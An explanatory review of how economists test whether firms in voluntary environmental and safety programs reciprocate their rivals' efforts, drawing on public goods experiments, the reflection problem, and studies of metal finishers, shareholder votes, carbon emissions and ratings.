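# Do firms cooperate when their rivals do? Field evidence from voluntary industry programs

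## Conditional cooperation and voluntary industry programs

Conditional cooperation means contributing more to a common good when others contribute more, even when free riding (enjoying the good without contributing) would be more profitable. Economists have measured it mostly in laboratory experiments with students, and in most samples it is the most common behavior. Companies face similar choices. Since the 1980s, firms in chemicals, power generation, finance and, more recently, artificial intelligence have promised to do more for safety or the environment than the law requires. Keeping these promises costs each firm money, while much of the benefit goes to its rivals and the public. If firms match one another's restraint as many people do, such promises could hold with little help from government; otherwise, any program that works must succeed for another reason.

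### The public goods game

The laboratory evidence comes from a simple game. Each member of a group receives an endowment *e* and decides privately how much of it, *g*, to put into a common pot. Every member then earns

*e − g + m × (the group's total contributions)*

where *m* is the amount that each member, giver or not, receives for every unit in the pot. The game is a dilemma when *m* is below 1 but *m* times the number of players is above 1: giving loses money for the giver and makes money for the group.

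In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) gave each member of a four-person group 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a common pot. Each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every member (*m* = 0.4), so the giver lost 0.6 while the group as a whole received 1.6. Each player ends with 20 tokens if all four keep everything and 32 if all four give everything. A lone free rider among three full givers ends with 44, and the givers with 24 each. Keeping the tokens earns a player the most whatever the others do, so a player who cares only about money gives nothing.

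In an ordinary round of this game, a player who contributes little may be selfish, or may be willing to give but expect the others not to. To distinguish these motives, the experimenters asked 44 undergraduates in Zurich for two decisions. The first was an unconditional contribution, made without knowing what the others would do. For the second, each student filled in a 21-line table, stating how much he or she would give for each average contribution the other three might make, from 0 to 20. A random draw then chose one member of each group whose table would count, and the unconditional contributions of the other three determined which line applied, so any line might cost the student real money. The students played only once, so nobody could profit from building a reputation.

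Of the 44 participants, 22 (50%) gave more as the others gave more. Thirteen (30%) entered zero for every level of giving by the others. Six (14%) matched the others up to about half the endowment and then cut back, and the remaining three fit none of these patterns. Even the conditional cooperators tended to give less than the others did. Only four of the 22 matched the others exactly, and only about 12% of the group's entries were higher than the average they were responding to.

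The sample of 44 students was small, but Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional Cooperation*, pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 observations and again found conditional cooperation to be the most common type. Their data showed 61.3% conditional cooperators and 19.2% free riders, as reported in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

It is less clear why people cooperate conditionally. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) describes an experiment in which 845 people filled in the table twice, once for human partners and once for computers that contributed at random and earned nothing. Of these participants, 76% cooperated conditionally with humans and 69% did so with computers. Only 7% did so with humans but not with computers, as would be expected of people who really wanted to reciprocate. Many participants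 may have misread the game and thought that matching others would earn them more, though the experiment cannot rule out that habits of fairness carried over to the computers. The difference matters a good deal for firms because they employ people to work out what a program will cost, so any part of the laboratory result that comes from confusion should not be expected to apply to them.

Companies also make decisions in groups. Morone and Temerario (2016), in *Are dyads conditionally cooperative?*, gave the same kind of task to pairs who had to agree on one answer. A little over a third of the pairs were conditional cooperators and 18% were free riders. Pairs still reciprocated, though apparently less than individuals did, and pairs of students are very different from a board of directors.

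### Why giving decays

When the same people play repeatedly, contributions usually fall, partly but not only because free riders discourage everyone else. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) had 140 students fill in the table and play ten rounds in groups that the experimenters reshuffled each time. Before each round, the students stated what they expected others to give. Contributions fell in all six sessions.

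The two economists then simulated the game under different assumptions. When players gave exactly what they expected others to give, contributions stayed at their opening level of about 8 tokens. Contributions declined when players followed the tables that students had filled in, and also when every player followed the same average table, so that there were no free riders. The average table comes to roughly 1 token plus 0.425 for each token the others give. Players who follow it and expect each round to repeat the last go from 8 tokens to about 4.4, then 2.8, then 2.1. Contributions in real groups fell more slowly because people revise their expectations gradually. Contributions decline because people match each other incompletely, and free riders only speed up the decline. Fischbacher and Gächter concluded that lasting cooperation needs further support, such as punishment, communication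 or well-designed institutions.

Cooperation does not always decay, however. In *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025) ran ten rounds with 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages, in fixed groups of five. Groups split early into high and low contributors and seldom changed course. When about 60% of members gave more than the average in the first few rounds, the group was very likely to finish with high contributions. An industry is more like these fixed groups than like reshuffled strangers, since the same companies face one another for decades. If firms reciprocate, the conduct of a program's first members could strongly affect how much firms cooperate later.

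### Three kinds of voluntary program

Outside the laboratory, firms' contributions include scrubbers, safety audits and reduced emissions, usually made through a program. *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union* (Börkey and Lévêque, 1998), a survey for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), classifies these programs by how much government takes part.

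Firms or their trade association draw up industry codes on their own, and the survey calls these codes unilateral commitments. It cites a count of 88 collective codes worldwide. Half were in the chemical industry, and nearly all of those belonged to the industry's Responsible Care program. The codes tend to be vague. For instance, the European electricity industry's code committed members to take an interest in research on efficient uses of electricity and to make information available to customers. Most codes set no numerical targets and do not provide for monitoring or sanctions.

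In government-run voluntary programs, a public body sets the terms and companies decide whether to join. The most studied is the US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 program, which asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. Some programs offer only a logo or public praise, but others offer substantial rewards. Denmark offered energy-intensive companies a rebate on its carbon dioxide tax if they paid for an independent energy audit and made the investments it showed to be profitable within a set number of years. Companies that didn't keep to the agreement had to pay back the tax they had saved.

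In a negotiated agreement, or covenant, a government and an industry or firm settle on a target, often with regulation as a fallback. Börkey and Lévêque reported more than 300 such agreements in the European Union, about two thirds of them in Germany and the Netherlands. German industry pledged in 1996 to cut its energy use per unit of output by 20% between 1990 and 2005, and the federal government said it would hold back two planned rules, on waste heat and energy audits. Critics pointed out that energy efficiency had been improving faster than that before the agreement.

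The German case shows that meeting a target can mean little if nobody knows what firms would have done anyway. A fair test needs a measure of conduct that covers firms outside the program as well as members. Coglianese and Nash (2016) observe in *Motivating Without Mandates*, their review of government programs, that such measures are rare. The United States has one for toxic pollution, the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), a public register of the toxic releases that individual industrial facilities report. Congress created the register in 1986, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) traces its origin to a 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, and to a serious release at a similar plant in West Virginia the next year.

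Facilities in certain industries that handle listed chemicals above set amounts must report each year how much they release, treat or recycle. The list now includes more than 800 chemicals and chemical categories, according to EPA's *TRI Overview*. The register itself sets no limit on pollution; EPA describes publicity as the incentive to improve. It is especially useful to researchers because facilities must report whether or not their owners have joined a voluntary program. Its weakness is that facilities supply their own figures and small users of a chemical fall below the reporting threshold.

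### An industry's good name as a common good

Pollution usually harms people other than the polluter, so a profit-seeking firm has little reason to spend money on reducing it. In *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, Lenox (2003) explains why firms might still act, and why they might need to act together. Customers, campaigners and legislators can punish dirty firms through boycotts, lawsuits and new rules, but they usually cannot tell clean firms from dirty ones. Reliable measures of environmental performance are few, and a clean firm's claims about itself are hard to verify. If outsiders could tell firms apart, each firm would look after its own reputation. Instead, they judge the industry as a whole, so one company's accident harms the others too. After Bhopal, investors marked down the shares of other chemical companies along with those of Union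 Carbide, the plant's owner.

The industry's reputation is therefore a common good in the sense of the game. Suppose an industry has 50 equal-sized firms and a dollar spent on safety adds five dollars to the value of the industry's reputation. Each firm gains ten cents, so the firm that spent the dollar loses 90 cents on net. In the game's terms, *m* is 0.1 and the group's return is 5.

Firms in real industries differ in size, which affects how the evidence should be interpreted. A company with 30% of the industry in the example would collect $1.50 for each dollar it spent, so it would gain from paying even if no other firm did. A large firm's steady contributions therefore don't prove that it is reciprocating. Lenox cites similar theoretical work, in which some firms sustain a program because its failure would cost them more than membership does.

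Membership can also bring private benefits that the game leaves out. It may count as evidence of due care in a lawsuit, or reassure a customer, even when the member performs poorly. A program that does not screen its applicants may therefore attract poor performers who join for these benefits, a problem known as adverse selection.

Punishment, which helps keep laboratory groups cooperating, is also harder to impose in voluntary programs. A trade association cannot compel companies to join, antitrust law limits what members may do to a rival, and a company that dislikes a penalty can resign.

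### Three accounts of what firms do

Firms may reciprocate, spending more on the common good when comparable companies do and less when they see those companies slacking, even if the law and their own circumstances stay the same. Laboratory results suggest that firms would match each other's effort only partly, that a minority would contribute nothing whatever the others did, and that effort would decline over time unless something sustained it. Reciprocity also requires that firms can observe one another's effort. The experimenters made sure that participants could do this, but many industry programs do not.

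Firms may also shirk by joining a program and then not doing what it requires. Like firms that free ride by staying out, they exploit the efforts of others. If shirking is common, members should perform no better than similar outsiders, and membership is symbolic participation, which brings recognition but little or no change in conduct. Some of this occurred in EPA's Performance Track, a program meant for environmental leaders. Coglianese and Nash recount that the agency's inspector general found that some members had more violations or toxic releases than the average for their sector and that many had missed their commitments. *Calling all volunteers* (2020), a review of such programs, concludes that monitoring and enforcement make free riding by participants less likely, and that most programs have too little of both.

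The remaining explanation is that firms join for regulatory relief, meaning the lighter inspection, enforcement or rules they receive or expect for taking part. Firms that join for this reason need not care what other members do. Mexico's Clean Industry Program gave plants two years free of inspection once they had corrected the violations an auditor found. It drew larger and dirtier plants that had been facing fines. After the two years, members were as likely to be fined as non-members, which may still have been an improvement given their history.

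Relief can also be collective. If an industry cleans up to head off a new law, every firm escapes the law, including those that did nothing. The absence of regulation is then a common good, and firms can free ride on it as they can on the industry's reputation, so the two accounts partly overlap.

Evidence on voluntary programs in general initially favors the relief account. The OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy* judged their environmental effectiveness "often questionable". Coglianese and Nash found that the measurable effects were small and that programs worked best under a regulatory threat, the prospect that government will impose binding rules if voluntary action fails. But that threat could also encourage reciprocity by persuading each firm that its rivals are about to act. An industry-wide rise in effort is therefore consistent with either account, and distinguishing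 them requires data in which rivals' conduct changes while government pressure stays constant.

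## Telling reciprocity from shared regulatory pressure

When many firms join a voluntary program in the same year, economists usually try to separate the influence of peers from that of a shared threat with a regression, a statistical estimate of how joining varies with several things at once:

*J = a + b × P + c × T + d × X + error*

Here *J* is 1 if a firm joins and 0 if it does not, *P* is the share of the other firms in its industry that join, *T* is the regulatory threat, and *X* is the firm's own traits, such as its size and past pollution. Researchers want *b* to measure the peer effect, which is how much comparable firms' behavior changes a firm's own, whatever the reason. If *b* is 0.4, a firm is four percentage points more likely to join when the share of its peers that join rises by ten points. Reciprocity would make *b* positive, but so would several other things.

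### The reflection problem

*Economic Analysis of Social Interactions* (Manski 2000) distinguishes three reasons why members of a group behave alike. Endogenous interactions occur when a person's behavior varies with the group's behavior, as when a firm joins a program because its rivals have joined. Contextual interactions occur when behavior varies with the group's characteristics. For example, a small supplier might join because large, well-known companies dominate its industry, whether or not those companies have joined. Correlated effects occur when firms act alike because they resemble one another or face the same regulator, without influencing one another.

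Of the three, only endogenous interactions produce feedback, where persuading a few firms to join leads others to join, and those lead still more. If firms act alike because they face a shared threat, persuading a few does not lead the rest to join.

Manski called the difficulty of separating these explanations the reflection problem. In a lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006), he compared it to watching a person and a mirror image move almost simultaneously. The image might cause the person's movements or reflect them, or both might be responding to something outside. More observations of the same kind would not help, because telling these possibilities apart requires some knowledge of optics and human behavior.

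Part of the problem is that an industry's rate of joining is the average of its firms' decisions, so it already reflects the regulatory threat and the firms' traits. A researcher who uses that average as an explanatory variable in the regression is using the firms' behavior to explain that same behavior.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher has data on many industries of 50 firms each. Half the industries face the threat of regulation, and each firm in them joins a program with probability 0.6. In the other half, each firm joins with probability 0.1. Firms decide independently of one another, so the true peer effect is zero.

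The researcher regresses a firm's decision to join on the share of its peers that join, without controlling for regulatory threat. The peers' share rises from about 0.1 in an unthreatened industry to about 0.6 in a threatened one, and a firm's own chance of joining rises by the same 0.5. The slope is therefore close to 0.5 ÷ 0.5, or 1, as if firms copied their peers almost perfectly.

The slope is slightly below 1 because the peers' share varies a little by chance within each kind of industry. The variance of the joining probability across industries is 0.0625, and chance adds 0.165 ÷ 49 to the variance of the peers' share, which gives a slope of 0.95. With only 11 firms per industry, the slope would be 0.79. Students in the public goods game, who really were responding to one another, matched each other much less closely than the firms in either case.

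Including each firm in its own industry's average makes the problem worse, because the slope is then exactly 1 in any data, as Manski shows. Angrist (2014), in *The perils of peer effects*, calls such estimates "vacuous" when the regression contains no other variables. Leaving the firm out, as here, gives an estimate that reflects only how similar the members of a group are.

Adding an accurate measure of threat brings the slope in the example down to zero, but threat is hard to measure. If the researcher misclassifies one industry in five, the slope falls only from 0.95 to 0.92, because the peers' share is a better guide to the threat than the researcher's own variable. In general, a group's average acts as a stand-in for any condition that its members share and the researcher has failed to measure (Moffitt 2001, *Policy Interventions, Low-level Equilibria and Social Interactions*).

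A perfect measure of threat can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose that firms respond to their peers, with a true effect of 0.5, and that the threat directly raises a firm's chance of joining by only 0.25. The first firms to react draw in others, and this feedback doubles the threat's effect to 0.5. Joining rates settle at 0.1 without the threat and 0.6 with it, as before. From these averages alone, nobody could tell an industry of reciprocators from one whose firms ignore each other. Reciprocators' decisions would cluster somewhat more than they would by chance, but Moffitt warns that clustering is evidence of influence only if the firms share no unmeasured conditions, which is rarely a safe assumption.

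### Evidence that would separate the accounts

Better evidence comes from situations in which the two accounts predict different conduct.

| Evidence | If firms reciprocate | If firms respond to a shared threat |
|---|---|---|
| Order of joining | A firm is likelier to join after comparable firms have joined | Joining follows news about regulation, whoever joined earlier |
| A shock that reaches only a firm's peers | The firm moves in the same direction as its peers | The firm does not move |
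| A change in threat while peers' conduct stays the same | The firm's effort changes little | The firm's effort rises or falls with the threat |
| Peers' effort, as opposed to their membership | The firm does more when peers do more, and less when they shirk | The firm's effort follows the threat, and may fall if peers have done enough to prevent regulation |
| Exits from the program | Remaining members cut back | Remaining members carry on while the threat lasts |

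The order in which firms join is the easiest evidence to collect and the weakest. It rules out early members copying later ones, but the firms most exposed to a regulatory threat may join first and less exposed firms later, without either group influencing the other. Researchers must also assume how long influence takes to pass between firms. Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, notes that studies of social influence typically offer no evidence for the delay they assume, which ranges from none to a generation.

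Shocks that reach only the peers are more convincing. Moffitt describes an intervention, such as a tax or subsidy, that applies to only one of two members of a group. Suppose two firms each match 40% of the other's effort, and a subsidy directly raises the first firm's effort by 10 units. After the firms adjust to each other, the first firm's effort is up by 11.9 units and the second's by 4.8. Dividing 4.8 by 11.9 recovers the 40%, even if the firms share a regulator, provided that nothing else affecting them changed with the subsidy.

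The second firm must also have no reason of its own to react to the subsidy. This condition can easily fail within an industry, because a fine on one company may warn its rivals that inspections are coming, and a subsidy may let the recipient cut its prices. Studies that isolate peer influence among firms therefore depend on events that directly affect only the peers. In research on people, Angrist (2013), in *The Perils of Peer Effects*, judged that the strongest evidence comes from designs that change peers' characteristics independently of a person's own, and that studies using these designs had found few socially important causal effects.

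A change in the threat of regulation helps distinguish reciprocity from shared pressure when it affects some firms in an industry more than others. If it affects all of them equally, their conduct changes together, and either explanation could account for it. The withdrawal of a threatened rule is especially informative, because firms that acted only to avoid the rule no longer have a reason to spend money on the program.

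Evidence on firms' effort comes closest to what laboratory experiments measure, but most data on voluntary programs record only which firms joined. Rivals may know little more than that, since membership is usually public but spending on cleaner equipment often is not. Manski complained that empirical researchers never asked whether individuals observed the behavior of the groups that were supposed to influence them.

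Exits also need to be interpreted with care. A company may leave a program because it has learned that the regulatory threat is fading, and the others may then reduce their efforts for the same reason. An exit with a cause specific to the company, such as a takeover by an owner with different policies, would be a cleaner test of reciprocity.

### Other reasons to follow a rival

Even a well-designed test may establish only that firms influence one another, and reciprocity is just one kind of influence. Manski distinguishes three channels, through which one agent's action can change another's preferences, expectations or constraints (the options open to it).

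Reciprocity works through preferences, and so does some imitation, as when managers dislike being the only company outside a program. Other imitation works through expectations, because firms assume that their rivals know something they do not. Learning also works through expectations, but a firm that learns first checks its rivals' results, and orders an audit if one saved a rival money.

Competition for reputation can lead a firm to join a program after its rivals do, even without any goodwill towards them. Once several rivals carry the program's logo, customers may refuse to buy from a firm without it, so joining becomes profitable. The firm might even prefer that its rivals stay out, so that it can be the only one with the logo.

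These motives lead to different behavior when conditions change. Reliable published figures on costs and savings should make a firm that is learning from its rivals rely less on their example, but should not affect a firm that is reciprocating. If peers stop making an investment that has proved profitable, the learner continues and the reciprocator cuts back. An imitator may be content with membership even if no member does the work the program calls for. Competition for reputation should be strongest where buyers can see which firms belong and care about it, as with consumer brands, and weaker among makers of industrial chemicals or machine parts.

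Manski recommends running controlled experiments and asking people directly what they want and expect. Asking may work less well with companies, because their managers have an interest in describing their motives favorably.

### Acting early to prevent a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how firms can prevent a law by cutting pollution early. In the model, citizens who want regulation must pay to organize and lobby. Before they do, firms can voluntarily cut pollution enough that a campaign is no longer worth its cost.

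Suppose a law would be worth 30 to campaigners and a successful campaign would cost them 10. If firms voluntarily provide improvements worth slightly more than 20, the law would add less than 10, so a campaign would not be worth its cost. If easier organizing cuts that cost to 4, firms must provide slightly more than 26 to prevent a campaign. A stronger threat therefore produces larger voluntary improvements, even though no law is passed and no firm cares about fairness.

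Firms trying to preempt regulation also have a reason to watch one another. If rivals have already done enough to hold off the law, a firm gains nothing by spending more. If they have fallen slightly short, it may spend more to close the gap. A reciprocating firm would do the opposite, spending more when its rivals have done a lot and less when they have done too little. Data on peers' effort could therefore distinguish reciprocity from preemption, but data on program membership could not.

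The three economists tested the model with data on US states, using membership in conservation groups as a sign of regulatory threat. According to the summary in *Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers* (Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton 2009), firms reduced toxic releases faster in states with larger memberships. This fits the model, though such states may also have more customers and employees who care about pollution. The result shows that firms respond to pressure, but not whether they respond to one another. As in the worked example, a researcher who ignored conservation membership would find firms in the same state cutting releases together and might mistake this for a peer effect.

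### Metal finishers and the threatened water rule

Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton studied metal finishing, an industry that faced a voluntary program and a threatened rule at the same time. Metal finishers plate and coat metal parts, and most are small private companies. Of the 3,401 US establishments in 1997, 97% belonged to firms with a single site.

Metal finishers faced a real threat of new wastewater limits from 1995 to 2003. In 1995 the EPA proposed limits for makers of metal products and machinery, including metal finishers, and in 2001 it proposed a stricter and broader version. In 2003 it exempted metal finishers from the final rule, after its analysis showed that the limits would close half of the industry's job shops, which finish parts for other companies.

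The voluntary Strategic Goals Program began at the end of 1997 with the support of four trade associations. Members promised to meet seven goals by 2002, measured against 1992 levels. These included halving their water use, cutting releases of organic chemicals by 90% and halving the metals they released to air and water. In return they received free audits, technical help and access to an online tool that compared their performance with other members'. By 2002, 550 facilities had joined.

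Brouhle and colleagues collected data on 199 facilities that reported to the Toxics Release Inventory, 65 of which were program members. They left out facilities that joined in 2000 or 2001, which had little time to change before the program closed. The inventory exempts facilities with fewer than ten employees, about half the industry, so the sample represents the industry's larger facilities.

The researchers first estimated each facility's probability of joining from its emissions, its exposure to the rule, its record of violations, its neighborhood and other traits. They then used this predicted probability, in place of actual membership, to explain the change in air emissions between 1995–96 and 2002–03. They did this to account for self-selection, since facilities that expect to cut emissions anyway may be the most likely to join.

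Membership in the main trade association had the largest effect on joining, raising the probability by 38 percentage points. The association had helped create the program and urged its members to enroll, so members may have been responding to their peers' example or simply to advertising. Facilities were also more likely to join in states with stricter environmental regulation and in states where environmental groups raised more money.

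The effect of the threatened rule on joining was less certain. The researchers measured exposure as the share of a facility's air emissions that came from chemicals covered by the 1995 proposal, reasoning that the same processes pollute both air and water. Among the 166 facilities with complete earlier records, going from no exposure to full exposure raised the probability of joining by 17 to 20 percentage points. In the full sample, the estimate was smaller and statistically insignificant.

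The regression did not include the share of a facility's peers that had joined, so it cannot measure a peer effect. Facilities in California and Illinois, which have many metal finishers, were less likely to join than otherwise similar facilities elsewhere. The researchers suggest that membership may have spread little between neighbors, but the evidence for this is weak because Michigan and Ohio also have many metal finishers and showed no clear difference.

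Between 1995 and 2003, average emissions fell by 7% among members and by 56% among non-members, though the second figure largely reflects a few very large polluters. After adjusting for other differences, Brouhle and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of the program over the whole period. Facilities whose emissions shifted away from the chemicals threatened with regulation cut their total emissions significantly more, whether or not they had joined the program. The researchers interpret this as a response to the threat.

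This second result is less conclusive than it appears, because the researchers calculated the threat variable from the same emissions they were trying to explain. For example, a facility might emit 100 pounds of threatened chemicals and 100 pounds of others. If it halves the threatened chemicals for any reason, such as a customer wanting a different coating, its total falls by 25% and the threatened share falls from a half to a third. The regression would then show the pattern that the researchers attribute to the rule. The result shows that emission changes were concentrated in the threatened chemicals, which is consistent with a response to regulation but doesn't prove one.

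The program's effect also changed over time. Up to 1999–2000, a facility with a ten-point higher predicted probability of joining ended with total air emissions about 21% higher than otherwise expected. From then until 2002–03, the same difference was associated with emissions about 26% lower. Members thus appeared to shirk at first but later outperformed non-members, just as the EPA was proposing its stricter rule. Brouhle and colleagues suggest that members may have been trying to persuade the agency that regulation was unnecessary, or that the program's technical advice took time to reduce emissions.

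Reciprocity may also explain why effort rose, since members could compare their performance through the online tool. In the laboratory, however, cooperation usually declined. Testing for reciprocity would require data on whether individual members did more after seeing others improve. The 2003 exemption might also have shown whether members kept up their efforts once the threat had gone, but the program had already closed and the study's data end that year.

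The preemption model also casts doubt on this study's method, which assumes that the strength of a state's environmental groups in 1996 affected emissions only by encouraging facilities to join. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found that firms cut releases faster where conservation groups were strong. If that pressure acted on metal finishers directly, some of the program's apparent effect is due to the threat of regulation.

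An Ohio program makes it easier to separate the effect of official attention from that of membership. In 2007 the state's environmental agency invited 100 of its largest toxic polluters to join the Tox-Minus Initiative and set their own reduction targets. Forty-four of them joined, along with nine uninvited facilities. Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton (2016), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs*, compared emissions before and after the program, matching similar facilities. Invited facilities significantly reduced their air emissions whether or not they joined. The invitation materials threatened no regulation, but the researchers think firms may have expected mandatory cuts if voluntary ones failed. Members did make larger cuts than non-members in emissions that the federal Clean Air Act already regulated.

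## Whether firms join because their peers do

Shareholder votes sometimes provide a shock that directly affects only a firm's peers. Investors in US companies can propose measures at the annual meeting, such as greenhouse gas emissions targets for the company. Whether such a proposal gets 51% or 49% of the votes is largely luck, and the company's competitors have almost no influence on the result.

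### Rivals of companies with a close vote

Cao, Liang and Zhan (2019), in *Peer effects of corporate social responsibility*, used these votes to compare competitors of companies whose shareholders had narrowly passed a proposal on social responsibility with competitors of companies whose shareholders had narrowly rejected one. This design avoids the reflection problem. Regulatory threats should on average be equally strong in both groups of competitors, so a later difference between them is probably due to the vote.

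In a 2017 draft of the article, Cao, Liang and Zhan used data on 1,407 votes held between 1997 and 2011 and on 3,452 competing firms. They treated two firms as competitors if the product descriptions in their annual filings were similar enough. They measured conduct with scores from KLD, which rates firms for socially minded investors. KLD credits firms with "strengths", such as recycling, and marks them down for "concerns", such as substantial emissions. The combined score could range from −4 to 4, and its standard deviation among the competing firms was 0.42.

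A year after the vote, competitors of companies that had narrowly passed a proposal scored 0.16 points higher than competitors of companies that had narrowly rejected one. The two groups had not differed significantly before the vote. The response varied a good deal with the relationship between the firms.

| Firms compared | Gap in score a year after the vote |
|---|---|
| All competitors | 0.16 |
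| Competitors, where products were most alike | 0.17 |
| Competitors, where products were less alike | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Competitors that many financial analysts followed | 0.20 |
| Competitors that few analysts followed | 0.09 |
| Partners in a business alliance | 0.48 (only 217 observations) |
| Similar firms that did not compete | −0.03 (not significant) |

Competitors also tended to improve in the area the vote concerned. After an environmental proposal passed, their environmental scores rose by 0.20, while their employee relations scores hardly changed.

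The estimate is less precise than one would expect from 5,507 observations, because they come from only 135 votes and all the competitors of one company react to the same vote. Very few votes end within a point or two of 50%, so the researchers used those within about 16 points of it, fitted a trend and measured the jump at the 50% line. When they halved the range of votes, the gap fell to 0.10, which was still statistically significant.

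The competitors' response may also have been partly symbolic. Their strengths rose by 0.07, but their concerns did not change significantly, which suggests that they started new initiatives without doing noticeably less harm.

The votes were advisory, and some companies ignored them. Competitors' scores rose by 0.27 when filings or news reports showed that a company had carried out a passed proposal, and fell by 0.05 otherwise. Competitors apparently responded more to action than to promises, as reciprocating firms would, but a rival's action is also a greater competitive threat than its promise. Companies also choose whether to carry out a proposal, so this comparison isn't random in the way the vote was.

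### Why a rival's good deed was bad news

Investors' reactions give some indication of the motive. Over the three days around the vote, competitors' shares returned 0.58 percentage points less when the proposal narrowly passed than when it narrowly failed. If social responsibility mainly improved the industry's reputation, one company's commitment should have helped its competitors and raised their share prices. Sim (2018) quotes Liang as calling a passed proposal "bad news for rival firms" because it threatens them competitively.

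In the draft, Cao and colleagues attributed the competitors' response mainly to herding, meaning that firms copied one another without working out whether it was profitable. They pointed out that competitors later lost a little market share, and that the fall in share prices was concentrated among firms short of finance. In the published article, they instead describe a strategic response to a competitive threat, noting that share prices fell more for firms that would find it harder to catch up.

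Neither version attributes the response to reciprocity, and the share prices fit a fear of falling behind better than they fit reciprocity. But they don't rule reciprocity out. Investors may have marked the shares down because they expected these firms to spend money matching their rival, which the firms would also do if they were reciprocating.

### Carbon emissions among competitors

The KLD scores partly reflect policies and reports, which a company can produce without polluting less. *Green links*, by Asgharian, Dzieliński and colleagues, instead uses carbon intensity, the tons of carbon dioxide a firm emits per million dollars of revenue. It follows companies worldwide from 2004 to 2019, using a database of the competitors, customers and suppliers that companies name in filings and announcements. The competitor sample contains about 17,000 company-years with emissions data.

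When a competitor's carbon intensity fell by 100 tons, a firm's own fell by about 3.5 tons the next year, after the researchers subtracted the industry average for each year. This response was clearly small. Students in Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment matched more than 40% of what they expected others to give, though the two figures are not directly comparable because each firm was responding to one competitor out of several.

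Two further tests support a causal interpretation. In the first, the effect disappeared for the same pairs of firms in years when neither reported the other as a competitor. This suggests that the effect comes from active competition rather than a lasting similarity between the firms.

The second test used national rules and guidelines on sustainability reporting, which governments introduced at different times. After a foreign competitor's home country introduced them, a firm's carbon intensity fell by about 14 tons, or 3.4% of the average. This is close to a shock that affects only a firm's peers, but a multinational may have plants or investors in the competitor's country, and may expect its own government to follow. Firms also responded only where the public at home cared more about the environment than the public in the competitor's country, so pressure at home seems to have been necessary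 as well.

Asgharian and colleagues found no comparable effect between customers and suppliers after controlling for industry trends. This counts somewhat against reciprocity as an explanation, since reciprocity should develop at least as easily between long-standing trading partners as between rivals. Firms also responded less to competitors with a smaller market share than their own, as would be expected if they feared losing customers.

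Other findings are harder to interpret. The effect was stronger in industries dominated by a few large firms. Losing customers to a rival matters more in these industries, but firms can also watch one another more easily and so reciprocate. The effect was also stronger in industries where environmental problems affect profits, which the researchers attribute partly to firms learning about cleaner technology from each other.

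### When ratings and disclosure draw attention

A firm may also change its conduct because attention to its peers makes its own record more conspicuous. Sharkey and Bromley (2015), in *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?*, studied what happened when KLD extended its ratings to the 1,000 largest US public companies in 2001 and to about 2,000 smaller ones in 2003. KLD chose these companies by size, so they had not volunteered and their environmental records did not affect the choice. The sample was 252 firms that reported to the Toxics Release Inventory between 2000 and 2004.

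When the share of a firm's product-market peers rated by KLD was one percentage point higher, the firm's toxic emissions were about 6.6% lower the next year. At that rate, a ten-point rise would cut emissions by about half, which is hard to believe. The estimate may be this large because the researchers measured emissions as the logarithm of pounds released plus one. On this scale, a fall from 10,000 pounds to 5,000 counts as 0.7, and a fall from 10,000 to zero counts as 9.2. A few firms that stopped reporting emissions could therefore have had a very large effect on the result.

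Another difficulty is that the ratings spread in the same two years for everyone, so Sharkey and Bromley could control for general changes over time only with a straight-line trend. Anything else that cut emissions unusually fast in those years might look like an effect of rated peers. Sharkey and Bromley acknowledge that they cannot claim causation without random assignment.

Firms with a poor rating cut emissions as more of their peers were rated, but only in highly competitive or heavily regulated industries. Firms with good, mixed or neutral ratings did so in all industries. Unrated firms did not respond on average, but those in heavily regulated industries did.

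Reciprocity doesn't explain this pattern well, because a reciprocating firm should respond to its peers' emissions cuts. Sharkey and Bromley measured whether KLD had rated a firm's peers, not whether those peers had cleaned up, and the effect of having rated peers hardly changed when they added the peers' own emissions to the analysis. A firm worried about how it compares with its peers may respond as soon as the ratings begin.

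Cho, Kim and Yang (2021), in *Governance Externalities of Climate-Related Disclosures*, found a similar effect among neighbors, which need not be competitors. A plant's emissions fell after another company with a plant in the same county began publishing information about its climate risks and emissions. The analysis excluded the disclosing companies. It used 6,304 yearly observations of US plants between 2010 and 2019, with emissions data from a federal program that requires large emitters of greenhouse gases to report.

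Emissions fell at companies' plants in counties where a neighbor started disclosing, but not at the same companies' plants elsewhere, which makes a change of policy at headquarters an unlikely explanation. The fall was larger in counties with richer and better-educated residents, and it occurred at both private and publicly traded companies. Cho and colleagues conclude that disclosure drew the attention of residents and activists, who then watched every plant in the area more closely.

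On this account, the neighbor's disclosure matters, but the firm is responding to the public rather than the neighbor. A local event, such as the election of an environmentally minded official, could also have caused both the disclosure and the cuts. Emissions at nearby plants were no different in the years before the disclosure than in the year it began. This makes a gradual local trend less likely but doesn't rule out an event in the same year.

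### Adopting a policy and joining a program

None of these studies measures whether firms join a voluntary program, so none identifies a peer effect on joining. Asgharian and colleagues come closest by testing whether companies adopt a policy on reducing emissions after their competitors do. Like membership, such a policy is public and easy to announce.

These policies seemed to spread between competitors, but the effect vanished when the researchers subtracted each industry's average for the year. This suggests that whole industries adopted policies at different times without their members copying one another. However, subtracting the average would also hide any tendency of firms to follow their industry's general practice rather than a particular competitor. Competitors' policies also had no reliable effect on a firm's actual carbon intensity.

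This seems to conflict with the evidence from shareholder votes, where competitors added initiatives but did not measurably reduce harm. The two studies cover different countries and periods, and a contested shareholder vote may draw more attention than an ordinary policy announcement. The evidence from votes deserves more weight on whether firms copy initiatives, because chance largely decided which firms had rivals affected by a vote.

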